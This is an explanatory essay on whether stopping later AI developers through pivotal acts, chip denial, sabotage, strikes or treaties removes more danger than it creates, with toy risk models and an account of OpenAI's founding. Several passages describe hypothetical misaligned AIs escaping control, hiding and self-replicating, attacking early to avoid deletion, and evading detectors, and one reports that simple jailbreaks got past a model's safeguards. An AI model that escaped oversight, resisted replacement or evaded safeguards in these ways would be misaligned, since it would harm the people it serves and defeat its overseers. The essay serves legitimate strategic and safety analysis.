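# Would Stopping Later AI Developers Create More Danger Than It Removes?

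## What does stopping later AI developers mean, and who proposes it?

Stopping later AI developers means preventing companies, states or other groups from building advanced artificial intelligence after someone else has built a safe version. Writers on AI strategy have proposed methods ranging from withholding computer chips to bombing data centres. The idea began among AI safety researchers who feared that machines much more capable than humans would escape human control. It has since spread to writers on national security, who also fear what a rival state could do with such machines under its control.

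Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend and does not pursue harmful goals of its own. Compute means the specialised chips that AI runs on, including graphics processors (GPUs), and the data centres and power that keep them running. A later developer is anyone who builds advanced AI after a safe one exists, and residual risk is the chance of catastrophe from later developers if nobody stops them.

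### Why one safe AI is not enough

If a company builds an aligned superintelligence, its competitors will still have their chips, their engineers and whatever research is public, and some of them may be less careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He guessed that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argued that building something too weak to be dangerous does not help because, like a sponge, it would be safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from catching up and destroying the world six months later.

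He did not explain how he arrived at these numbers. Later estimates from the same institute are similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These guesses cover only how fast others would catch up. The chance that they would then cause a catastrophe depends partly on whether the first AI can protect everyone.

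Yudkowsky and his colleagues call the remedy a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its examples include preventing hostile superintelligences and making people much more intelligent. Until late 2021 "pivotal" could also describe catastrophes, but since then researchers have kept it for good events that "upset the current gameboard". Most later debate uses the term more narrowly, for a single action, usually one that relies on advanced AI, large enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces, which represent superintelligences. A weak, safe AI is another low card, so the dealing continues. A joker that keeps any more aces from coming up would end the game.

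### "Burn all GPUs"

By September 2021, Yudkowsky was using "melt all GPUs" as an example of such an act in online discussions with other researchers. He imagined an AI that would design microscopic self-replicating machines and release them into the open air to find the world's GPUs and melt them. *AGI Ruin* changed the phrase to "burn all GPUs", and people kept using that version.

He offered it as an example, not a plan. He called it "a mild overestimate" of what an AI would have to be able to do, and said he would not do this particular thing because the tiny machines would have to work in a complicated, open environment and would be needlessly hard to align. He chose an unrealistic example because every real candidate he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss in respectable politics, and because he could tell indignant readers that he didn't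 advocate this one. He did not reject this kind of act in general, though. In 2021 he said he had a different one in mind that would be easier to align and was also outside normal politics, but he did not name it.

Yudkowsky also used the phrase to test proposals for making AI safe. He would ask whether a proposal could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He thought many clever-sounding proposals failed this test, because either the system could not do anything so powerful, or it could and the proposal no longer made it easy to align.

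The test rests on his claim that there are no "pivotal weak acts". He argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop other developers, and that an AI strong enough to stop them could kill everyone if its alignment failed. If people could stop them without AI, they would have no reason to wait for it. In 2021 a reader raised a counterexample under the heading *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*. Destroying the chip factories would require no AI, and the reader reckoned that it might delay disaster by ten years, a long time to someone who expects it within six months to two years. The reader doubted that the world would obviously be better for it. But the example shows that states already have the physical means to stop much AI development and lack only the agreement to do it. The 2022 argument assumes that a powerful AI would take the place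 of that agreement.

Yudkowsky's own proposals have since shifted towards getting the agreement. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he defends that statement as a call for lawful force by states under a treaty, and rejects attacks by individuals as both wrong and useless. He argues that if one AI company is ruined, the others will buy the chips it would have bought.

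This later version of the proposal does not include a safe first AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so the ban would cover today's leading developers too. The later developer is now a state or group that refuses to join the agreement.

### The measures, from mildest to most severe

The mildest step is to deny a rival chips, which doesn't require advanced AI and is feasible because so few firms make them. MIRI's governance team points out that American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the lithography machines needed to make the best chips, and three companies dominate the market for the memory they use. A firm in ASML's position could refuse a customer by itself, but usually a government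 restricts sales through export controls.

Some people also support chip denial without any interest in pivotal acts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The motive there is national advantage at least as much as safety.

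The next method is covert sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* as part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrent in which states sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. A well-placed or blackmailed insider could alter the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or hackers could make the GPUs fail slightly more often, so that the finished AI performs worse than expected. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the victim may never find out. This method suits an intelligence service better than a company, which might have the skill but would be committing crimes against a competitor with no state to protect it. Better AI would make the hacking easier, though existing tools are already enough for some of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a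 single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

In an open cyberattack, the same attackers delete code, or attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. They use much the same means as before, but the victim can see what has happened and may respond.

Ordinary states could also launch military strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary but note that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. On 1 March 2026, during hostilities in the Middle East, drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The attack shows that such strikes are possible without advanced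 AI, but it is weak evidence that a state would use them to slow a rival's AI, since it isn't publicly known whether these data centres were even supporting military operations.

Seizing the world's compute differs from striking a single project because it has to reach every project. It could happen largely by consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give each member 120 days to move any chip cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. If a country broke the rules, whether or not it had signed, members could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware as a last resort, normally after sanctions had failed. Under the draft, any unauthorised development beyond its limits would be presumed to aim at superintelligence,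 so the accuser would not have to prove intent.

A coalition led by the United States and China could attempt all this with inspectors, police and conventional forces. A company acting alone, or a single state whose rivals have nuclear weapons, would instead need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. People usually suggest getting one by building an AI far ahead of everyone else's. The idea of seeking such a lead also has support outside AI safety circles. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such a programme as a bid for monopoly and expect China to attack it before it succeeds.

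The last measure, lasting control of chip production, may involve less violence than a seizure, but it has no obvious end. Somebody would have to track every new AI chip from the factory onwards until alignment is solved, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. Controlling hardware alone would not be enough for that long. They cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would restrict research as well. The coalition would not need advanced AI, but it would need Taiwan and the Netherlands. MIRI thinks that if it also included China, the United States and their close allies, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. A company acting alone would again need its AI to do what those allies would otherwise do.

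### Intending, threatening and acting

People who argue about these measures often run together three things: intending to stop rivals, threatening to stop them, and doing it.

A company might secretly plan to use its first aligned AI against its competitors and never get the chance. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to the intention itself because of the harm it does before anyone acts. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he prefers a change of course that many people and institutions bring about together. It is unclear whether any company plans to use its AI against competitors. According to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, the AI laboratories do not appear to be aiming for such a pivotal act. If so, aligning their own systems would not stop later developers.

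A threat has to be public, and it works best if nobody ever carries it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that attacks "or the threat thereof" could keep leading developers from rushing ahead. Yudkowsky now also wants force to work as a threat. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, diplomats should tell it plainly that conventional weapons will destroy the data centre unless North Korea shuts it down. He thinks that vague warnings cause wars, and cites the view that Hitler misread Britain's messages about Poland in 1939. He complains that his critics describe a conditional threat by states as a call for bombing.

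A pivotal act is carried out without warning, while MAIM depends on rivals knowing about the threat (although states would simply carry out the espionage and quiet sabotage at its lower end). For some measures, a warning would defeat the purpose. Covert sabotage works as long as the victim blames bad luck, and if a company announced that it was about to burn everyone's GPUs, the police or a military would probably try to stop it.

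A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to an assault that seems imminent. The draft treaty claims a right to "pre-emptive actions" and cites the self-defence article of the UN Charter, yet bombing a half-built data centre looks preventive in the ordinary sense. The treaty's defenders can reply that superintelligence might cause disaster as soon as it is built, so waiting until the threat is imminent would be too late.

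### What stopping them could cost

Any of these measures might make the world more dangerous. The plan alone may frighten competitors into hurrying or make a laboratory secretive. An attack may start a war, a risk Yudkowsky accepted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, where he wrote that nuclear-armed allies should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Developers under threat may also move into secret programmes, where fewer outsiders can check what they are building.

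A company or state that can stop everyone else may be too powerful for anyone to hold to account. Scher and colleagues concede that even their international agreement opens some routes to authoritarian rule, but they judge the present course worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

The benefit of a measure is the part of the residual risk that it removes, which will seldom be all of it. For example, the value of a strike that sets a rival back by a year depends on whether anyone uses that year to make the next attempt safer.

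## How much danger remains if later developers are left alone?

The remaining danger depends on how many later projects there are, how likely each one is to end in catastrophe, and whether they tend to fail together. Nobody knows any of these values, so the numbers below are invented, only to show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

### Risk per project and risk in total

Let p be the chance that a single project causes a catastrophe, and N the number of projects. Each project then has a chance of 1 − p of ending without one. If the projects are independent, so that one project's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance that all N end safely is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

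1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 2% and N = 20, that comes to about 33%. At 35 projects it passes one half.

Better defences would lower p, the risk from each project. If they cut p to 0.2%, the total risk from 20 projects would fall to about 4%. When each project's risk is small, the total is close to p times the number of projects, so making each project ten times safer helps about as much as having a tenth as many projects. In theory, then, better defences are a real alternative to stopping later developers.

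If all 20 developers use the same safety method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the total risk stays at 2% however many developers join. The real situation is probably somewhere in between. For example, there might be a one-in-ten chance that the standard method has a hidden flaw that gives each project a 20% chance of catastrophe. The average project would still carry a 2% risk, but the total for 20 projects would be about 10%.

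| Assumption | 20 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 33% | 87% |
| 0.2% each, independent | 4% | 18% |
| 2% each, all succeed or fail together | 2% | 2% |
| One-in-ten chance of a shared flaw, which gives each project a 20% risk | 10% | 10% |

The assumption that the projects' risks are independent accounts for the whole difference between 2% and 33%. It is also why the figures in the first two rows keep rising as more projects start. Arbital's comparison with dealing cards until an ace turns up makes the same assumption.

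It's probably only half true. The 2% could be a one-in-five chance that a project's AI attacks people, on its own account or on its owner's orders, multiplied by a one-in-ten chance that the rest of the world fails to stop it. Shared safety methods link the projects' chances of an attack, and shared defences link the chances that an attack succeeds, because a weakness that lets one attacker through will often let the next one through.

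Some projects will also be riskier than others. If nineteen careful developers each carry a 0.2% risk and one careless developer carries 20%, the total risk is about 23%, and nearly all of it comes from the careless one. Stopping that developer would reduce the risk far more than stopping the other nineteen.

### The case that the risk stays high

Yudkowsky expects developers to keep trying. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes a passage of *AGI Ruin* in which he says that if somebody stopped Facebook's laboratory, "some eager open-source collaborative" would destroy the world a year later. If each later developer's chance of destroying the world is close to 100% with present methods, as he believes, it hardly matters whether the developers' risks are independent, because a single later developer is enough.

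Solving alignment would not necessarily reduce the danger. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines a world where more and more people own an AGI that obeys them and can improve itself, and asks how long it will be before one of them orders their AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. It argues that better network security probably wouldn't be enough, because the AGI could build self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and stay hidden until it had worked out an attack that would succeed. This argument assumes that a lot of industry, and its supply of power and materials, could go unnoticed, so it is stronger for attacks that need little equipment.

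Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, looked at the problem from the defenders' side in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He supposed that careful people already have AGIs under control, and asked whether those could protect everyone from an AGI that a careless group had let loose. He was pessimistic. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them: an attacker needs to release one pathogen, while the defenders have to protect whole populations. The defenders' AGIs would also work under restraints that the escaped one would ignore. Their owners would mostly obey the law and respect other people's property, and they might not trust their own AGIs enough to give them a free hand. So a defence could be technically possible and still not happen, because responsible people would refuse to authorise it. (Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world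 hypothesis" makes a similar point about any technology that puts mass destruction within easy reach.)

Critch has sketched a possible defence, an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He did not say this would be enough. Yudkowsky replied that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader pointed out that a false alarm would mean firing on innocent people's equipment, possibly in China or Russia.

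The detector may be the hardest part. People could not watch that much activity, so complicated software would have to do it. That software would take in data from untrusted machines and need constant updates, which would make it hard to secure against an intruder cleverer than its makers. A more hopeful commenter noted that engineers can already build devices that are practically impossible to hack, by giving them fixed code, very few inputs and duplicate computers that check one another. This approach might protect the trigger of an emitter, but it would be much harder to apply to the part that decides when to fire.

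### The case that the risk falls

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thinks the search for a single pivotal act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of what unaligned AI might do, and using up the opportunities a rogue AI would need to grow. For example, if aligned AIs have already fixed most software flaws and taken most of the easy online work, a later rogue AI will have fewer computers to take over and less money to earn.

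On this view, the order in which AIs arrive matters a great deal, because a later AI would usually be weaker than the ones already running and its owners would have fewer chips. Governments and companies could contain it by cutting off its servers, money and human helpers, so nobody would have to prevent it from existing. That works only if the AI needs things that other people can withhold, and Christiano and Byrnes disagree about whether it would. Byrnes worries about attacks that need few resources and that defenders have to stop the first time.

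A misaligned AI might also reveal itself by acting before it was strong enough to win, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why. The AI might expect its developer to replace it within months and prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion. It might overestimate its chances, or want something much smaller than control of the world. Failed attempts would warn everyone else and give them something to study, but they would not reveal an AI that was waiting until it was stronger.

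Shared safety methods would help too. If the first developer publishes its alignment method, later developers can copy it, which lowers p and makes their projects less independent. They will probably use the method if it doesn't make their AIs much slower or more expensive. If it does, the careless developer in the earlier example is the most likely to skip it.

Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect it to, for instance by helping people invent new biological weapons. Others worry that it could find the submarines and mobile missiles that nuclear deterrence depends on, but the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's search for them. Both sides could be right, because they are discussing different weapons. But attackers can choose which weapons to use, so strong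 defences around submarines would help little if nobody could stop a new pathogen.

### How quickly others catch up

Much of this depends on how long the leader stays ahead. The best public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers measure the lag by taking a new open-weight model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, first did as well.

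*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

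Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

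So for today's models, Yudkowsky's guess that an open-source group would need a year looks too long, if anything. But these followers are organisations like Z.ai, which was worth $65 billion in July 2026, rather than groups of volunteers. Only a few organisations can train such models. Many more people can use one, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year.

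N is hard to count because it depends on the kind of danger. A million copies of one model share the same training, so if the model has a harmful goal of its own, the copies will tend to fail together, and it makes sense to count them as roughly one project. But if the danger is that somebody uses a copy to attack people, every new user adds to the risk.

Public scores may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers can leak into its training data. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public set of mathematics problems, about one point below Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, it scored 42%,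 while Mythos Preview scored 80%.

A model can have a general score close to the leaders' and still be far behind them in a dangerous skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, only 95 days behind the leaders at its release. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

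Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the gap in hacking ability for longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a slightly longer figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. By December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the best open-weight model could match a closed model from June on three simulated networks. AISI thinks the gap has roughly held, but the skills available to anyone with enough hardware have grown a lot.

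### What defenders did with a head start

Hacking is also the field where a developer has tried using its lead for defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Within five months of the announcement, GLM-5.3, which also had strong hacking skills, was available to everyone.

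Z.ai told reporters in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in reporting that its safeguards are weak, but CAISI had already found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, never refused in ten tests of whether it would help write attack software. In any case, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. This is a reason to doubt that followers will copy the leaders' safety methods as quickly as they copy their abilities.

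Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix, and publishing the fix before then can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from these fixes and wrote working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A five-month lead therefore gives defenders less than five months of safety, though software developers could recover much of the lost time by sending out fixes sooner after publishing them.

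### From today's models to dangerous ones

All these measurements are of models that cannot take over the world, and the lag could be quite different for models that can. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. The simulated networks in its July tests also had no defenders, which made the attacks easier than they would be against a well-protected company.

The true lead could be longer or shorter than the published one. It could be longer because, as Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. It could be shorter because a second closed company may be much closer to the leader than any open-weight model is. A government that stole the leader's weights would have no lag, and Rendall and colleagues mention the view that spies could make any advantage short-lived.

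The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the same four-month lag could cover a much bigger difference in ability, which would help defenders if the leading developer is the safe one. It would help them less with work that takes a fixed amount of time in the physical world, such as vaccinating people or replacing vulnerable equipment.

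The leaders also have more hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese company whose model matches an American model's score may therefore be able to run far fewer copies. That gives the Americans a real advantage if defence means having many AIs search for flaws and intruders, but a small one if a single copy can do the damage.

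## Does planning to stop rivals do harm before anyone acts?

A company that hopes to stop later developers with its own AI would have to prepare for years, and its competitors might find out. In 2022, Critch objected to a company even intending to use its AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He used "force" to cover hacking, threats and tiny robots that destroy hardware, as well as AI-written media campaigns to get competitors closed down by legal means.

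### How a plan could do harm

Critch starts with hiring, because the company would need people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He expects them to be bad at working in good faith with other institutions, which would then stop helping the company. As the staff grew, they would know each other less well and might suspect that a new colleague with more conventional opinions would betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the chief executive should worry too, because an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the employer.

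Competitors would probably hear of a company's plan to stop them, because people change jobs. They might fear for their own safety as well as their property, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure someone. They would also see that whoever finished first could control the future and decide which theory of AI safety to try. Critch expects them to take more risks to finish first, perhaps planning a pivotal act of their own. Once the company with the plan had a powerful AI, its staff would also be in a hurry to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence, and it would be hard to stop them from doing something rash.

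Critch wrote less about governments, but his readers filled the gap. One thought that a company that threatened its competitors could expect police with search warrants or, in some countries, a missile. Another pointed out that every government would treat a company that had melted the world's GPUs as an enemy, so the company would need an AI that could defeat their armed forces. Governments that foresaw this would have a reason to seize the company early, while they still could. (Political scientists have a formal theory of how such fears lead states to attack first.)

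These claims are all predictions. Critch had heard the case for such plans from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious, but he knew of no successful AI company that agreed with them. The prediction about hiring is the most doubtful, since armies and intelligence services recruit people for secret and violent work and still cooperate with outsiders. It is easier to believe that a leaked plan would frighten competitors, at least once the company was close enough to AGI for them to take it seriously.

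A laboratory that expects an attack has more reason to hide its work and refuse to share safety research than one that faces only ordinary commercial rivalry. This would be so even if, as one reader objected, companies already have so many reasons to race that a secret plan would hardly speed them up.

### Is the reasoning behind such plans fallacious?

Critch also thinks the usual argument for these plans is a fallacy, but that is a separate claim, because a plan could rest on sound reasoning and still frighten everyone.

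Advocates of stopping rivals argue that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. They conclude that the group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts the premise, except that he would say "the world" lets the projects continue, not the group. He rejects the conclusion because somebody else could stop the projects. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

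Critch is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone. But advocates can repair the argument by adding the premise that nobody else will act in time, which several of his readers believed. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments had not banned it, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulation. AI should be harder to ban, because there is far more money in it and people understand plagues better than misaligned machines. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, because that would be easier.

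A single comparison is weak evidence, though. Another reader noted that the US government had adopted a costly policy of denying AI chips to China but had done nothing on that scale about gain-of-function research. A year later, the reader who first made the comparison conceded that events had slightly weakened it. But denying chips to a rival doesn't show that a government would restrain its own companies.

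The same reader objected, more damagingly, that Critch lists the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. The reader thought that aiming to act alone was more likely to succeed by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for frightened competitors. Critch answered that his critics were judging the act without the intentions that have to come before it. Neither gave a worked estimate, so neither has shown which route is easier.

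The timing supports Critch's argument. A plan starts to do harm when other people learn of it, but it does good only if this company builds an aligned AGI first and the plan then works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of all that is 10% and success would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points. The plan then reduces the risk by 3 points on average. If it frightens other developers into adding more than 3 points of risk, the world would be safer without it. When several companies are about equally advanced, each is less likely to be first, but its plan may frighten competitors just as much.

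Some readers wanted to keep the option of stopping rivals without making it anyone's plan. One suggested that nobody should found a company to do this, but that if good people happened to have an AI that could destroy all competing projects, they should use it. Good people would then not need to race each other, because each would be content for another to finish first. Having no plan would avoid the hiring problems and leave less for competitors to discover. But this approach would reassure competitors only if they agreed about who the good people were.

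### Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes

Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one. But he doesn't want AI companies to plan this use of force.

He therefore separates a pivotal outcome, a change that puts humanity on a safer course, from the way people bring it about. If a single institution built his "AI immune system" and imposed it on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. If some states and companies designed the pulse emitters and others installed them in their own territory, that would be a pivotal process. He expects a process to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and because no laboratory would have to hire people willing to attack its competitors. He doesn't predict that such a process would succeed.

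Yudkowsky answered that the immune system would need something like a world dictatorship to run it, and that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He had said "burn all GPUs", he explained, "to be frank about these things being scary". He has a point about this example. A country that refuses to let foreigners monitor its computers won't feel much safer because the demand comes from many governments instead of one company. But governments can negotiate in public and tell a hold-out exactly how to avoid an attack, which a company with a secret plan cannot do. (Whether joint action is safe enough is a larger question.)

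Another reader objected to the word "safer", arguing that a careful company that gives up pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that a disaster may become more likely overall. The reader compared this to American regulators blocking covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more from the virus. The reader also feared that if people came to see the whole subject as shameful, humanity would be unprepared for a situation where a pivotal act was necessary. That is a good reason to let researchers discuss pivotal acts in public, but they can do so without any company intending to carry one out.

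So Critch's charge of fallacy applies only to people who have not argued that everyone else will fail to act. His warning about fear holds up better, but none of these exchanges shows how strong the effect would be.

### The fear behind OpenAI

There is no announced plan of this kind to study. The nearest real case is the founding of OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made public how its founders talked about a competitor they distrusted. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their messages. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.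 Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI's relations with DeepMind were hostile from the start. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". He proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year each.

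By 2017 the founders had begun to suspect each other as they negotiated over a new for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to him that one goal of OpenAI was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company that could let Musk become a dictator. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while defending itself against his lawsuit, so it had an interest in making him look power-hungry, but the emails were written years before the lawsuit. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this struggle. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

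These emails support part of Critch's argument. The founders gave their suspicion of a rival's ambitions as a reason for building a competing laboratory, years before anyone was close to AGI. However, they suspected Hassabis of wanting to rule the world with AGI, which is different from planning to disable other laboratories, and their emails contain no evidence that he wanted either. This makes Critch's remedy look weaker, because if people fear the leading laboratory whatever it intends, having no plan to disable others will do little to reassure them unless the laboratory can prove it.

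The closest thing to a plan against a rival came from Musk's own circle. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes February 2018 messages from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a link between Musk and OpenAI. She told him that there was very little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully and suggested discussing it by phone. She named no method in the published messages, and they contain no sign that either of them acted. But her fear of a rival had turned into a wish to hold him back, which is how Critch would expect such plans to spread.

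### What else explains it

The founders had other motives. According to Fortune (2026), Musk told the court that OpenAI's origins went back to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. That suggests Musk feared Page wouldn't mind if machines replaced people, which has little to do with dictatorship. Some of the bad feeling came after the founding. Musk said in a deposition that Page stopped talking to him when Sutskever left Google for OpenAI.

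Google would have had competitors anyway. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, testified that his company was tracking DeepMind because its kind of AI promised breakthroughs in areas such as translation. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's early researchers about $1.25 million a year. Both companies had reasons to want good AI that didn't depend on fear of a dictator, although OpenAI might not have existed without that fear.

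The cost of compute explains much of what OpenAI did next. By 2017 the founders believed they would need billions of dollars. That July Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI* links the need for capital to fear, arguing that the founders sought money because they feared AGI in the hands of a single organisation, and that this created today's arms race. This overstates the role of fear. Fear helps explain why the founders wanted to compete with Google, but not why competing cost so much, and Google was buying hardware long before they were a threat to it.

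They also knew that racing was dangerous. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The same email proposed custom AI chips and a massive data centre.

### What the 2026 trial added

The trial produced sworn testimony about these motives but no ruling on them. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

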